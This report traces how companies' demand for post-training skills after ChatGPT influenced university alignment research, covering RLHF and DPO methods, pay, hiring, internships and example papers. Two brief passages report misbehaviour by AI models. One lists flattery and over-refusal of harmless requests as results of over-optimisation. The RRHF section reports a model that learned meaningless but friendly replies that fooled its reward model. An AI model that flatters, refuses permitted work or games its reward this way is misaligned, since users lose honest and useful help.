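# How firms' demand for post-training skills reached university alignment research: hiring, internships, compute grants and spin-off companies

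## What firms needed after ChatGPT and what universities could supply

Post-training is the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text, and it aims to make the model useful, safe or better at chosen tasks. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that depended on one form of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Other companies then began looking for people who could do RLHF, and university papers on it multiplied over the next few years. Firms offered salaries, compute, grants and investment to get post-training knowledge and people who had it, and this demand may have changed what academics chose to study. Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT simply made the subject interesting to everyone at once.

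### How post-training works

A language model begins as a base model, trained on trillions of words to predict what text comes next. It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

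RLHF turns the first behaviour into the second in three steps. The standard account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which described InstructGPT, OpenAI's post-trained version of GPT-3, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

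The second step produces a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a numerical score. The contractors do not supply the scores. They see several answers to the same prompt (between four and nine at OpenAI) and rank them, and each ranking breaks down into pairs in which one answer beat another. The reward model then has to find scores that make those results likely under a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

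P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

In the formula, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.135), or 0.88, so people should choose A about 88 times in 100. Scores of 13 and 11 would give the same result because only the difference matters. The penalty during training is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's choice. In this example it is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this step. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, which limits how exact any such model can be.

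In the third step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, at OpenAI) shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. A further term penalises the language model for drifting far from its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A language model optimised too heavily for these scores will produce answers that score well but that people dislike. Lambert lists padding, flattery and refusal of harmless requests as the usual symptoms.

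Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reached this by algebra. The goal in the third step of RLHF, high reward with limited drift, has a known best solution. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward in terms of the language model itself:

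r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The prompt is x and the answer is y. π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers and takes a great deal of computation to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only that difference. This leaves an ordinary classification problem. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and does so more strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

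Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and reported that it did at least as well as PPO in sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. Lambert, who has used DPO to build several models, estimates that it delivers 80 percent or more of the final performance for far less money and effort. He thinks reinforcement learning generally produces better results, though he calls the evidence mixed.

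### Why firms wanted the skill

The InstructGPT results had already shown the commercial value of post-training. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size they preferred the post-trained model 85 percent of the time, and contractors who had supplied none of the training data gave similar verdicts. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks that OpenAI's customers brought. A firm that owned a decent text predictor could turn it into a sellable assistant without much extra hardware, but it needed staff who knew how.

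OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT as a free research preview and said it was trained with the InstructGPT method, with slightly different data collection. According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023), OpenAI had pitched the product a day before launch as an incremental update and was astonished by the reception.

Few people had done this work on language models by then. All six entries from 2020 to 2022 in Lambert's list of prominent early projects came from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, and the InstructGPT paper has 20 authors. These figures are only indirect evidence of scarcity. The paper also gives an idea of how much practical skill the training required. Training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, so the team used one with 6 billion. Shuffling all the comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit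 after a single pass. Reinforcement learning damaged performance on some standard language tests until the team mixed in some of the original text-prediction training. A newcomer who had read about these problems could still expect to spend months on similar ones.

Companies soon had teams and senior positions dedicated to post-training. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the creation of ChatGPT and was running the company's post-training team when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him. Stanford HAI's notice for the seminar *ChatGPT and the Art of Post-Training* lists Barret Zoph, a speaker, as OpenAI's vice president of research for post-training.

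### What universities could supply

The main dates run as follows.

- June 2017: Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, train simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of short video clips.
- March 2022: OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
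- 13 March 2023: a Stanford group, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, presents a cheap imitation of an OpenAI model.
- 30 March 2023: a team centred on students at Berkeley and four other universities releases a chatbot, which it describes in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023).
- May 2023: another Stanford group publishes DPO.

Research on learning from preferences began before companies took it up. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work and say that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and co-authors from 2012 and 2014. Christiano's team applied the approach at a larger scale. They needed human feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of a person's time. Researchers were therefore interested in the subject well before ChatGPT,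 and some academic work on it after 2022 would have happened without demand from firms.

Universities lacked a model worth training. Taori and colleagues complained that academics had no easily accessible model close in ability to the closed commercial ones. They solved this problem by building Alpaca from two companies' products. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of base models, and the group used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 example instructions and answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost under $100. In a blind comparison by the group's five students, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89, though the group acknowledged that the comparison was limited in scale and diversity. The Vicuna team spent around $300 training a larger LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users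 had shared. The team claimed that Vicuna reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, but it used GPT-4 as the judge and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

Both projects stopped at the first step of the pipeline, and neither collected human comparisons or used reinforcement learning. DPO did the most to change this, because it let groups with modest budgets work on preferences too, using public sets of comparisons. One of the most widely used sets in open research came from Anthropic.

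From then on, universities could offer companies cheaper methods and graduates who had trained a model on preferences themselves. In October 2023, Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects, in a post titled *The AI research job market shit show (and my experience)*, that new RLHF papers had increased a lot since August and that he expected incoming graduate students to add more. By March 2025, less than two years after DPO appeared, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) listed at least 229 references, though not all of them were about DPO.

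### How the recipes changed

The skill that firms were paying for changed over time. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the changes through published models. In 2022 the one pipeline was InstructGPT's three steps. Meta's Llama 2, in July 2023, used several rounds of reinforcement learning and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A year later, Llama 3 used a reward model only to filter sampled answers, and was otherwise trained with fine-tuning and DPO over six rounds.

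In November 2024, the openly documented Tülu 3 added a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the model's answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the correct one or running tests on code, so no reward model is needed. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of training central to its R1 model in January 2025.

The recipes of 2026 are more specialised. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 began with about six separate teacher models, each strong in one domain. A single student model then wrote its own answers and learned, token by token, to match the predictions of the relevant teacher. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra use more than ten teachers. Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the change. First, reinforcement learning had become expensive, and training one model on mathematics, code and agent tasks together eventually improves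 one ability while weakening another. Second, specialists are cheap to make, and separate teams can build them in parallel. Third, the technique of training a student on its own answers with a teacher had matured. Several other developers, including those of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, do not report using it.

Lambert helped build Tülu, and a history like this has to rely on developers who publish, but the direction is fairly clear. In a March 2026 talk, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) said that work on human preferences was continuing, but more slowly and outside the industry's main focus. The basic skill has also become easier to learn. Manning's author page, *Nathan Lambert*, lists his 312-page textbook on RLHF, dated July 2026. Experience that was rare in early 2023 would not by itself have set a candidate apart three years later.

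### Preference alignment and the rest of alignment

Preference alignment is research on training models from comparisons between answers, including RLHF, DPO and their variants. It is one part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The wider field also includes theoretical work and the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. They also accepted that it does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, although they pointed out that several proposals for such systems use RLHF as a building block. In a footnote, they observed that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to improve their own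 products, without aiming to advance alignment. The same experiment can therefore count as product development or as alignment research, depending on who does it and why. Commercial demand is most likely to show in preference alignment, so a rise in papers on DPO is weak evidence of how much work is being done in the rest of the field.

### Four channels

A channel is a way commercial demand could change what university researchers work on. A trace is a sign on a paper that points to a channel.

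| Channel | What the firm gives | What the firm gets | Trace on a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Salary and access to large models | A person who already knows post-training | None |
| Internships and joint papers | Some months' pay, supervision, models and data | Research results and a trial of a possible employee | A company affiliation or an internship footnote |
| Compute and grant programmes | Cash, model access, or compute credits (prepaid use of its machines or models) | Outside research on its products, and goodwill | Thanks in the acknowledgements |
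| Spin-offs (companies that members of a university group found on work begun there) | Shares, salaries and investors' money | The group's methods and people | A founder's company affiliation, if the company already exists |

Acknowledgements and author affiliations need careful reading as evidence of firms' influence on university research. The Alpaca announcement thanks Meta for the LLaMA models, but their release may only have enabled a project the students already wanted to do. The Vicuna team thanks a colleague for support with a computing cluster, but he worked at a university. The title page of the DPO paper lists Stanford and a non-profit research institute, but no company.

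Hiring is the hardest channel to see. If a doctoral student takes up RLHF in 2023 because she wants a job at OpenAI, she still publishes under her university's name, and her paper looks like one by a student with no interest in industry. The paper stays the same if she gets the job two years later. Any count of company links therefore leaves her out, even though she chose her topic because of commercial demand.

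## Hiring: experience with RLHF as a qualification for jobs

Hiring can change what universities study even if no company contacts a research group. Firms pay more for a skill that few people have, doctoral students notice which work leads to interviews, and some of them choose projects that let them show the skill. There is less evidence for each successive step. Government records and surveys cover pay and first jobs, and a few accounts and advertisements describe what employers look for, but hardly anything records why a student picked a topic.

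### One job search in 2023

Nathan Lambert spent the first eight months of 2023 building an RLHF pipeline at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. When he left that October, he wrote about his job search in Interconnects. He wanted to keep learning about RLHF and writing about it publicly, and he did not want to found a company or become a small part of a large one. The table lists employers in his order, from most to least academic.

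| Employer | Work on offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere for AI, the research arm of a model developer | Reinforcement learning specialist on a small research team | Rejected him after an on-site interview |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory | A loosely defined mix of advice, engineering and his own research | Made an offer, which he took |
| Scale AI, which sells training data | Post-training research with access to a great deal of data, and some work with customers | Made a verbal offer |
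| Mosaic, which Databricks had just bought | Work at a company trying to make RLHF easy to use | Made an offer |
| Meta's Llama team | Work on openly released models | Rejected him after an on-site interview |
| Google DeepMind | RLHF for models that handle more than text, or for language model agents | He withdrew |
| Contextual AI, a start-up | Part technical work, part scientific communication | Made a verbal offer |

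Four of the seven made an offer of some kind. Lambert barely tried OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most RLHF experience, because he thought OpenAI already had plenty of experts and had heard that Anthropic was happy with its tools and was hiring few researchers. Much of the demand he met came from organisations that were catching up, many of which wanted to assemble a first team and build a first RLHF pipeline. He had just done that and did not want to repeat it straight away. He said that fairly few people had done RLHF so far, but he expected that to change within six months.

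His account is good evidence that firms wanted the skill and struggled to find it, but he also had the advantages of a doctorate, a public reputation and knowing the founders of Contextual AI. The technical interviews mostly tested the inner workings of language models, training on several graphics processors and estimating memory use, rather than RLHF. His RLHF experience probably helped him more in getting interviews than in passing them.

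### What another year of study cost

Lambert put the top pay packages for new PhD graduates at $500,000 to $600,000 before ChatGPT and close to $850,000 by October 2023. A doctoral student who could get a job at the higher figure but stays at university for another year receives her stipend instead of that package.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and pay. Academic AI researchers in the data earned $87,000 on average in 2021. That average includes professors, and the students' reported earnings are lower, so $87,000 can serve as a ceiling for the stipend. Subtracting it from $850,000 puts the cost of the extra year to the student between $763,000 and $850,000 before tax. If her stipend stayed the same between the end of 2022 and October 2023, the cost of the year rose by $250,000 to $350,000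 over that period, whatever the size of the stipend.

The sum assumes that the package is one year's pay and that the firm would hire her without the degree, but Lambert's figures are for people who had finished. It also relies on one insider's report of the very top of the market. Typical pay was far lower, at least in the years before ChatGPT. In the Census data for 2011 to 2021, men doing AI research earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. These averages are in 2015 dollars and give less weight to very high earners. A gap of $36,000 to $65,000 a year might still influence a student's choice of career, but it is a tenth or less of the cost calculated above.

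Pay for top AI researchers in industry had been climbing for a decade before firms wanted RLHF skills. Akcigit and colleagues found that the best-paid 1 percent in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. Pay for the best-paid 1 percent in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. Growth became steep in the early 2010s, around the time that AlexNet, a neural network, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin and large technology companies expanded their research teams. The real gap was probably larger, because the data exclude unexercised stock options.

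This history makes it hard to say how much of the 2023 increase was due to RLHF. Lambert described a boom across generative AI, in which the highest offers raised pay for anyone willing to express a vague interest in the field. Jobs there were plentiful, while hiring in the rest of AI had largely frozen. A student could therefore earn much of the premium through other work on language models, such as making them run faster.

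### What employers asked for

Thinking Machines Lab's advertisement *Research, Post-Training* details what the company, whose founders include the ChatGPT developer John Schulman, wanted in applicants. The advertisement is undated and comes from a recruiter's site.

The minimum requirements are fairly general:

- fluency in the programming language Python and in at least one deep learning framework
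- the ability to debug training that runs across many machines
- a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject, or equivalent experience
- clear technical writing.

The list of preferred qualifications is longer, and the company encourages people to apply if they have at least some of them. It includes experience with RLHF, preference modelling or reward learning for large models, and with RLAIF, a variant in which an AI system supplies the feedback. It also includes experience running projects to collect human data, contributions to alignment research, and a PhD or equivalent research experience in industry. The salary is $350,000 to $475,000.

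A doctoral student who hasn't finished her degree would meet the minimum requirements. If she turned down a job at the bottom of that salary range to study for another year, she would give up at least $263,000, by the same subtraction as before. That figure is more useful than $763,000 for most students with a realistic chance of such a job.

On the application form, applicants tick the research fields in which they have completed work and could face a technical interview. The options include post-training, human data, reinforcement learning, safety and alignment. Applicants also state who supervised their research, and they can link to publications and describe three projects they are proud of. A student who reads the form can see how a paper on reward models would help her. A paper on another part of alignment would also help, so the advertisement gives her a reason to choose alignment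 research and a somewhat stronger reason to choose preference alignment.

Thinking Machines Lab calls this an "evergreen" post, kept open permanently to collect expressions of interest, and warns that there may be no immediate vacancy. The advertisement is therefore evidence of one employer's preferences, but weak evidence of the number of jobs. RLHF experience was an advantage but not a requirement.

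By January 2026 Lambert was himself recruiting for Ai2's post-training team. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* he listed the signals he looked for, and RLHF experience as such was not among them. He wanted junior engineers to have an almost fanatical drive to make progress. He wanted junior researchers to back up their claims, for example by finding out why a new idea improves a model, and he preferred one thorough piece of work to a long list of contributions. He saw middle authorship on too many papers as a small negative signal in a junior researcher.

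Public work mattered a lot in hiring. Lambert thinks one excellent blog post can prove rare understanding, and that one post of careless AI-generated text will end an application. He had seen more people succeed by contributing to open-source code than by joining open research groups. Few managed either, since most lack the hardware or give up too soon. He found two recent colleagues outside the usual application process. One had a blog and a reputation online. The other sent him a good email with blog posts on his current interests and had made useful contributions to open-source language model code.

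The shift from 2023 fits the changes in training recipes over the same period. Training had become much more complicated, and Ai2 needed people who could handle it. Lambert ideally wanted one engineer and one researcher with a PhD or similar years of experience. He also expected AI agents to make senior staff more valuable, because a team that can add features very quickly needs someone who knows which ones to add.

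He told doctoral students that they had little reason to finish their degrees if they did not want to become professors and had an offer to do modelling research at Google's Gemini team, Anthropic or OpenAI. He was much less keen on leaving for a product job at one of these companies, where he thought a newcomer would go unnoticed on the ordinary career ladder.

Employers' interest in public work did not change between the two posts. In 2023, many companies had looked at the code repositories and models on Lambert's CV, which he found easier to discuss than untidy research projects. He cited the Vicuna team as academics who became known by releasing things first. They released a model, training software, comparison data and a benchmark, and wrote papers about only some of them. Hiring may therefore affect the form of academic work as much as its subject. A student who wants to be noticed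 has a reason to release a downloadable model, and post-training is one of the few ways to make one on a university budget.

### Whether students chose topics to get hired

Students pay attention to the job market. Lambert says that people regularly ask him whether to leave a PhD for a job. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 254 recent AI PhD graduates of top-ranking US universities, and 48 percent gave future job opportunities as a top reason for choosing a US programme. However, their answers concern the choice of a country, and a person who moves to the United States for its labour market can still choose a thesis topic out of curiosity.

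Lambert predicted in 2023 that the rising cost of a PhD would change who took one. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of North American computing departments, has since reported a rise in doctoral applications. In 63 departments that reported every year, applications from domestic students rose from 4,444 in 2022 to 6,419 in 2025, and those from international students rose from 15,469 to 29,071. Better pay outside universities did not stop applications from rising. Many applicants may have seen the degree as a way into those better-paid jobs, but they may equally have wanted to study a subject that ChatGPT had made famous. Changes in other countries could also explain part of the international increase.

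New enrolments on computer science doctorates in these departments, however, fell from 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446 in 2025, according to a Computing Research Association survey. Stiffer competition for places gives applicants a reason to publish papers and release code before they apply, so firms' hiring might affect what they work on before they start a PhD. This is a guess, because the survey does not record what applicants had worked on.

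Lambert offered a different explanation for academic interest in post-training. He doubted that universities would be training important base models two to five years later, because computing requirements were growing so fast, but he thought they could still do fine-tuning, RLHF and safety research. He also expected new graduate students to explore the research ideas that ChatGPT had opened up, and did not mention their job prospects in that context. Both reasons would also have applied to a student with no interest in a company job, who might well have chosen the same topic.

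Companies can also influence research topics by setting the tests on which everyone competes. Eastwood's *Study* summarises a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which found that industry produced the leading results on AI benchmarks 91 percent of the time. Ahmed told Eastwood that if industry's benchmarks prevail, postdoctoral work is more likely to follow industry's lead. That would pull academics towards commercial topics whether or not they wanted to leave academia. This was a worry about the future, however, and the paper measured resources and results, not people's reasons.

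The evidence that employers' demand led students to choose preference research is mostly indirect. Employers said publicly that they valued this research, students paid attention to what employers wanted, and the best students had a lot of money at stake. It would be surprising if no student had chosen the topic for these reasons. But the same students had at least two other good reasons to choose it, and none of this evidence shows which reasons mattered.

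### Where new PhDs went

Most of the shift of new AI PhDs into industry happened before the demand for post-training skills, so that demand cannot explain most of it. Eastwood reports that roughly 70 percent of AI PhDs were taking jobs in private industry by the time of the *Science* paper, up from 20 percent two decades earlier.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the Taulbee data to count new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada by their first employer. The table shows the shares of graduates who went to industry, academia or government.

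| Year | Industry | Academia | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 63% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The share of graduates entering industry peaked in the year ChatGPT appeared and then fell for two years. The number entering industry hardly changed, while nearly all the growth in graduates went to academia. Stanford HAI concludes that the figures cast doubt on the idea of a brain drain from universities.

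The fall may not have lasted. The Computing Research Association has figures for 2025, although they cover PhDs from US universities in all of computing. Among graduates whose destination the departments knew, 63.1 percent went into industry in 2022, 54.8 percent in 2024 and 61.4 percent in 2025. Both sets of figures have gaps. The departments that responded in 2025 did not know where 578 of 2,093 US graduates had gone. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the survey's average response rate among US institutions at 73 percent.

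The total could have stayed flat even if companies greatly changed the kind of graduate they hired. Lambert describes 2023 as having plenty of jobs in language models and very few elsewhere, which would fit this pattern. A student who saw a steady number of places, most of them in one area, would have a stronger reason to move into that area than a student in a general boom. Neither survey separates post-training from the rest of AI, so this explanation remains untested.

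### What happens to publication after a move

People who take up a topic to get a job will, if they succeed, leave the university. The best evidence on what happens to their publications comes from the Census-linked study by Akcigit and colleagues, which followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, before ChatGPT. The study matched the names and affiliations on papers to employment records, and counted people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI or a closely related topic than in any other field. The proportion of academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 percent to 3.4 percent through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Researchers under 40 left at a higher rate, 6.6 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

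To estimate the effect of leaving academia, the study compares people who moved to industry with people who switched universities. Both groups were willing to change jobs, so the comparison is fairer than one with academics who stayed put. The study covers moves from 2004 to 2018, follows each person from three years before the move to three years after, and compares researchers of the same age and field in the same year. Before the move, the two groups' publication records had followed similar trends.

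Three years after moving, researchers who had gone to industry were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year than those who had moved between universities. They also wrote about 65 percent fewer papers (the estimate is −1.04 in natural logs). Their patents rose by 530 percent and their earnings by 63 percent relative to the same group.

Some of the fall may be due to who leaves. A researcher who has grown tired of writing papers is more likely to accept a company job, even if their earlier publication record is similar to that of someone who stays. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) used a different database and found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave. Their research tended to become less novel and influential afterwards.

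The loss could be larger for people who joined companies after 2022. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that almost every company had become less open in recent years. He reported that Google DeepMind had assigned all its staff positions to its Gemini models or to research that Gemini could use within a year. He also reported that Meta expected its generative AI staff to spend about 70 percent of their time directly improving its models. He withdrew from several companies partly because they would not let him share his work. Thinking Machines Lab is one exception, as its job advertisement lists publishing research among the duties.

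Departures also leave fewer academics to train the next generation, as Ahmed pointed out to Eastwood. Part-time arrangements used to soften this loss. Before ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), many company laboratories let established academics keep a university post so that they could go on teaching and supervising students. Professors disagree about whether these arrangements have become rarer, though Bari, of New York University, says they have.

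Hiring therefore lowers the number of university papers on a topic when students leave for companies, and raises it when the jobs attract new students. Suppose a group has ten students who each write two papers a year on preference alignment. If five leave for companies, the group's output drops from twenty papers a year to ten, and the five who left publish three or four a year between them instead of ten. If five new students then join and pick the same topic because of the jobs their predecessors got, the group is back to twenty. The number of university papers would be unchanged, even though half the group is new and the five most experienced people publish much less. If more than five had joined, the number would have risen despite the same loss of experience.

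The kind of research universities lose may matter more than the number of papers. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that universities are well placed to do long-term research on robustness, alignment and safety, which companies may neglect because of commercial incentives. A student who learns RLHF and leaves after two years will not do that research at a university, and her replacement has to start by learning RLHF.

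### Later careers as evidence of motive

The Stanford students who built Alpaca and developed DPO had the skills that firms wanted in 2023, but the jobs that such people go on to get do not reveal their motives. A student who later joined a large laboratory to work on post-training would have the same CV whether she had taken up the topic to get that job or had found the problem interesting, solved it well, and received an offer she had never planned for.

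She might also have gone into industry regardless of what she studied. In 2023, 72 percent of new AI PhDs in the Stanford HAI figures did so. At that rate, three or four members of a team of five students would join companies, and companies were especially keen on young researchers from leading universities. The members' jobs would therefore be evidence about their choice of topic only if the team's record was very unusual.

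Dates offer a little evidence about whether researchers chose their work because companies were hiring for it. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students joined Google in 2013, the year after their AlexNet result, and Akcigit and colleagues attribute the surge in demand for such researchers to breakthroughs of that kind. The AlexNet work led to the jobs and cannot have been a response to demand that came later. Alpaca and DPO are less clear, because they appeared four and six months after ChatGPT, when students could already see that companies wanted these skills. The Alpaca team gave a research reason for its project, the lack of a good model that academics could study, but a student could sincerely hold that reason and also hope for a job.

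Famous papers are a poor sample for studying how hiring changes research topics. People ask about the careers behind Alpaca and DPO because those projects succeeded. A better example would be a student who took up RLHF in 2023 purely for her career, wrote two papers that nobody noticed and went to work in another field, but she would not appear in a list of successful alumni.

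## Internships and joint papers

Companies can influence university students by employing them for a few months. A doctoral student usually applies to a research team, often because she already knows the work of someone on it. A staff member supervises her, and they choose a problem she can finish during the internship. The company gives her a salary, access to its computers, and the models and data the project needs. If the work succeeds, she and her supervisor write a paper, and the company decides whether they can publish it. She then returns to her degree, where she can continue working on the subject, but usually without the company's hardware or private data. Some interns later receive a job offer.

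Other arrangements last longer. In a part-time post, a student works for a company during term. In a joint doctorate, a company researcher and a professor supervise the thesis, which gives the company a say in several years of the student's research.

Internships were already common in language research before ChatGPT. For *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues looked up the CVs of 681 people who had published at ACL 2022, a leading computational linguistics conference held that May. Students made up 37 percent of the sample. Of the students with enough information online, 74 percent had interned at a company or won a company scholarship. The figure was 81 percent for students in the United States, 75 percent in China and 65 percent in Europe.

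These percentages are approximate. When a second annotator rechecked 20 of the authors, the two annotators agreed on whether a person had interned only 71 percent of the time, mostly because one found information the other missed. Students with company experience may also be more likely to put a CV online. Still, when companies began to want RLHF skills, they already routinely brought in doctoral students as interns and could simply offer them different projects.

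A company's control over publication could also affect which projects students choose. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, warn that private interests can lead researchers to abandon critical lines of work. They cite a 2020 New York Times report in which a Google researcher said the company had fired her over a paper about bias in AI. An intern with a new way to train chatbots is unlikely to face such a conflict, but she has only a few months and wants to publish, so she has a reason to avoid subjects that might embarrass her host.

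### Three papers on preferences

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, was working on cheaper forms of RLHF by April 2023. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2023) proposed a replacement for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used. Five of the six authors list only DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, as their affiliation. The sixth, Hongyi Yuan, also lists Tsinghua University. The Alibaba Research Intern Program supported the work, according to the acknowledgements.

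PPO needs four models in memory at once: the language model in training, a copy of its starting point, the reward model, and a further model that estimates how well an answer is likely to score. RRHF needs one or two. Before training starts, it collects several answers to each prompt, which can come from the model itself, from another model such as ChatGPT, or from people. A reward model or human judges then rank them. The language model also gives each answer a score p, the average log probability of its tokens (the words and word fragments that make up the text). Training reduces this loss:

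L_rank = Σ max(0, p_i − p_j), summed over pairs in which answer j ranks above answer i

Suppose answer A ranks above answer B, but the model gives A an average log probability of −1.2 and B −0.9. The pair adds 0.3 to the loss, so training makes A more likely and B less likely. Once A is at least as likely as B, the pair adds nothing. A second loss term trains the model to imitate the best answer in each group, as in supervised fine-tuning. The method added only 30 lines to the training code for Stanford's Alpaca.

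With Alpaca as the starting model, RRHF and PPO both had an average reward of −1.03 on Anthropic's public comparisons. Sampling the answers differently raised RRHF's score to −0.96. In human comparisons with PPO, RRHF won 27 times, lost 25 and tied 48. When the model generated fresh answers during training, its reward jumped to 0.34 because it had learned to produce friendly but meaningless replies that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

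A well-equipped university group could have done this experiment, because little in it depended on Alibaba's private resources. The base model came from Meta, the instruction data from Stanford, the comparisons from Anthropic and the reward model from a public repository. Training usually took four to six hours on eight graphics processors, the same number the Alpaca team used. Alibaba supplied most of the authors, supported the intern and probably provided the processors.

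*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) lists six authors at Johns Hopkins University and two at Microsoft. According to a footnote, the work took place during an internship at Microsoft. The intern is not named there, but is presumably the first author, Haoran Xu, whose only listed affiliation is Johns Hopkins.

The paper is about machine translation. Developers usually fine-tune a translation model to imitate human translations, which limits it to the quality of those translations. Xu and colleagues checked a standard set of human translations and found many of them mediocre. For translations into English, one automatic scoring model rated the output of their existing model, ALMA, higher than the human version 73 percent of the time, and another did so 60 percent of the time.

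They therefore collected three translations of each sentence, one each from a person, GPT-4 and ALMA. The two automatic judges scored all three. The best became the preferred answer, the worst became the rejected one, and the team discarded the third. Training then reduced this loss, where y_w is the preferred translation, y_l the rejected one and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)):

L = −log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x)) − log π(y_w|x)

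The first term is the DPO loss without the starting model, so CPO stores and runs one model instead of two. The second term rewards the model for giving the preferred translation a high probability, which keeps it close to good translations.

The team trained 12 million added parameters, about 0.1 percent of the size of the 13-billion-parameter model, on about 22,000 sentence pairs. For translations from English into five other languages, the score from one of the automatic judges rose from 82.66 to 85.74, compared with 83.83 for GPT-4. For translations into English, CPO scored 82.43 and GPT-4 scored 82.60. Ordinary DPO on the same data made the model slightly worse. However, adding the second term to DPO improved it considerably, so not all of CPO's advantage came from dropping the starting model.

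The same automatic judges chose the training examples and scored the results, so the model might only have learned to produce translations they score highly. To check, four bilingual speakers rated the old and new models' English translations of 400 Chinese sentences. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6, a smaller but real improvement. Scores on BLEU, an older measure of word overlap with a human translation, fell sharply in several languages. Xu and colleagues argue that BLEU is a poor guide when the human translation is worse than the model's.

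Microsoft supplied the internship and two co-authors. The training data also included 1,000 comparisons that the paper describes as internal and human-labelled, but these had minimal effect on the results. The main inputs were again available outside the company, since anyone could pay OpenAI for GPT-4's translations. Other researchers have since used CPO outside translation. *InPars+* (2025) used it in generating artificial training data for search systems.

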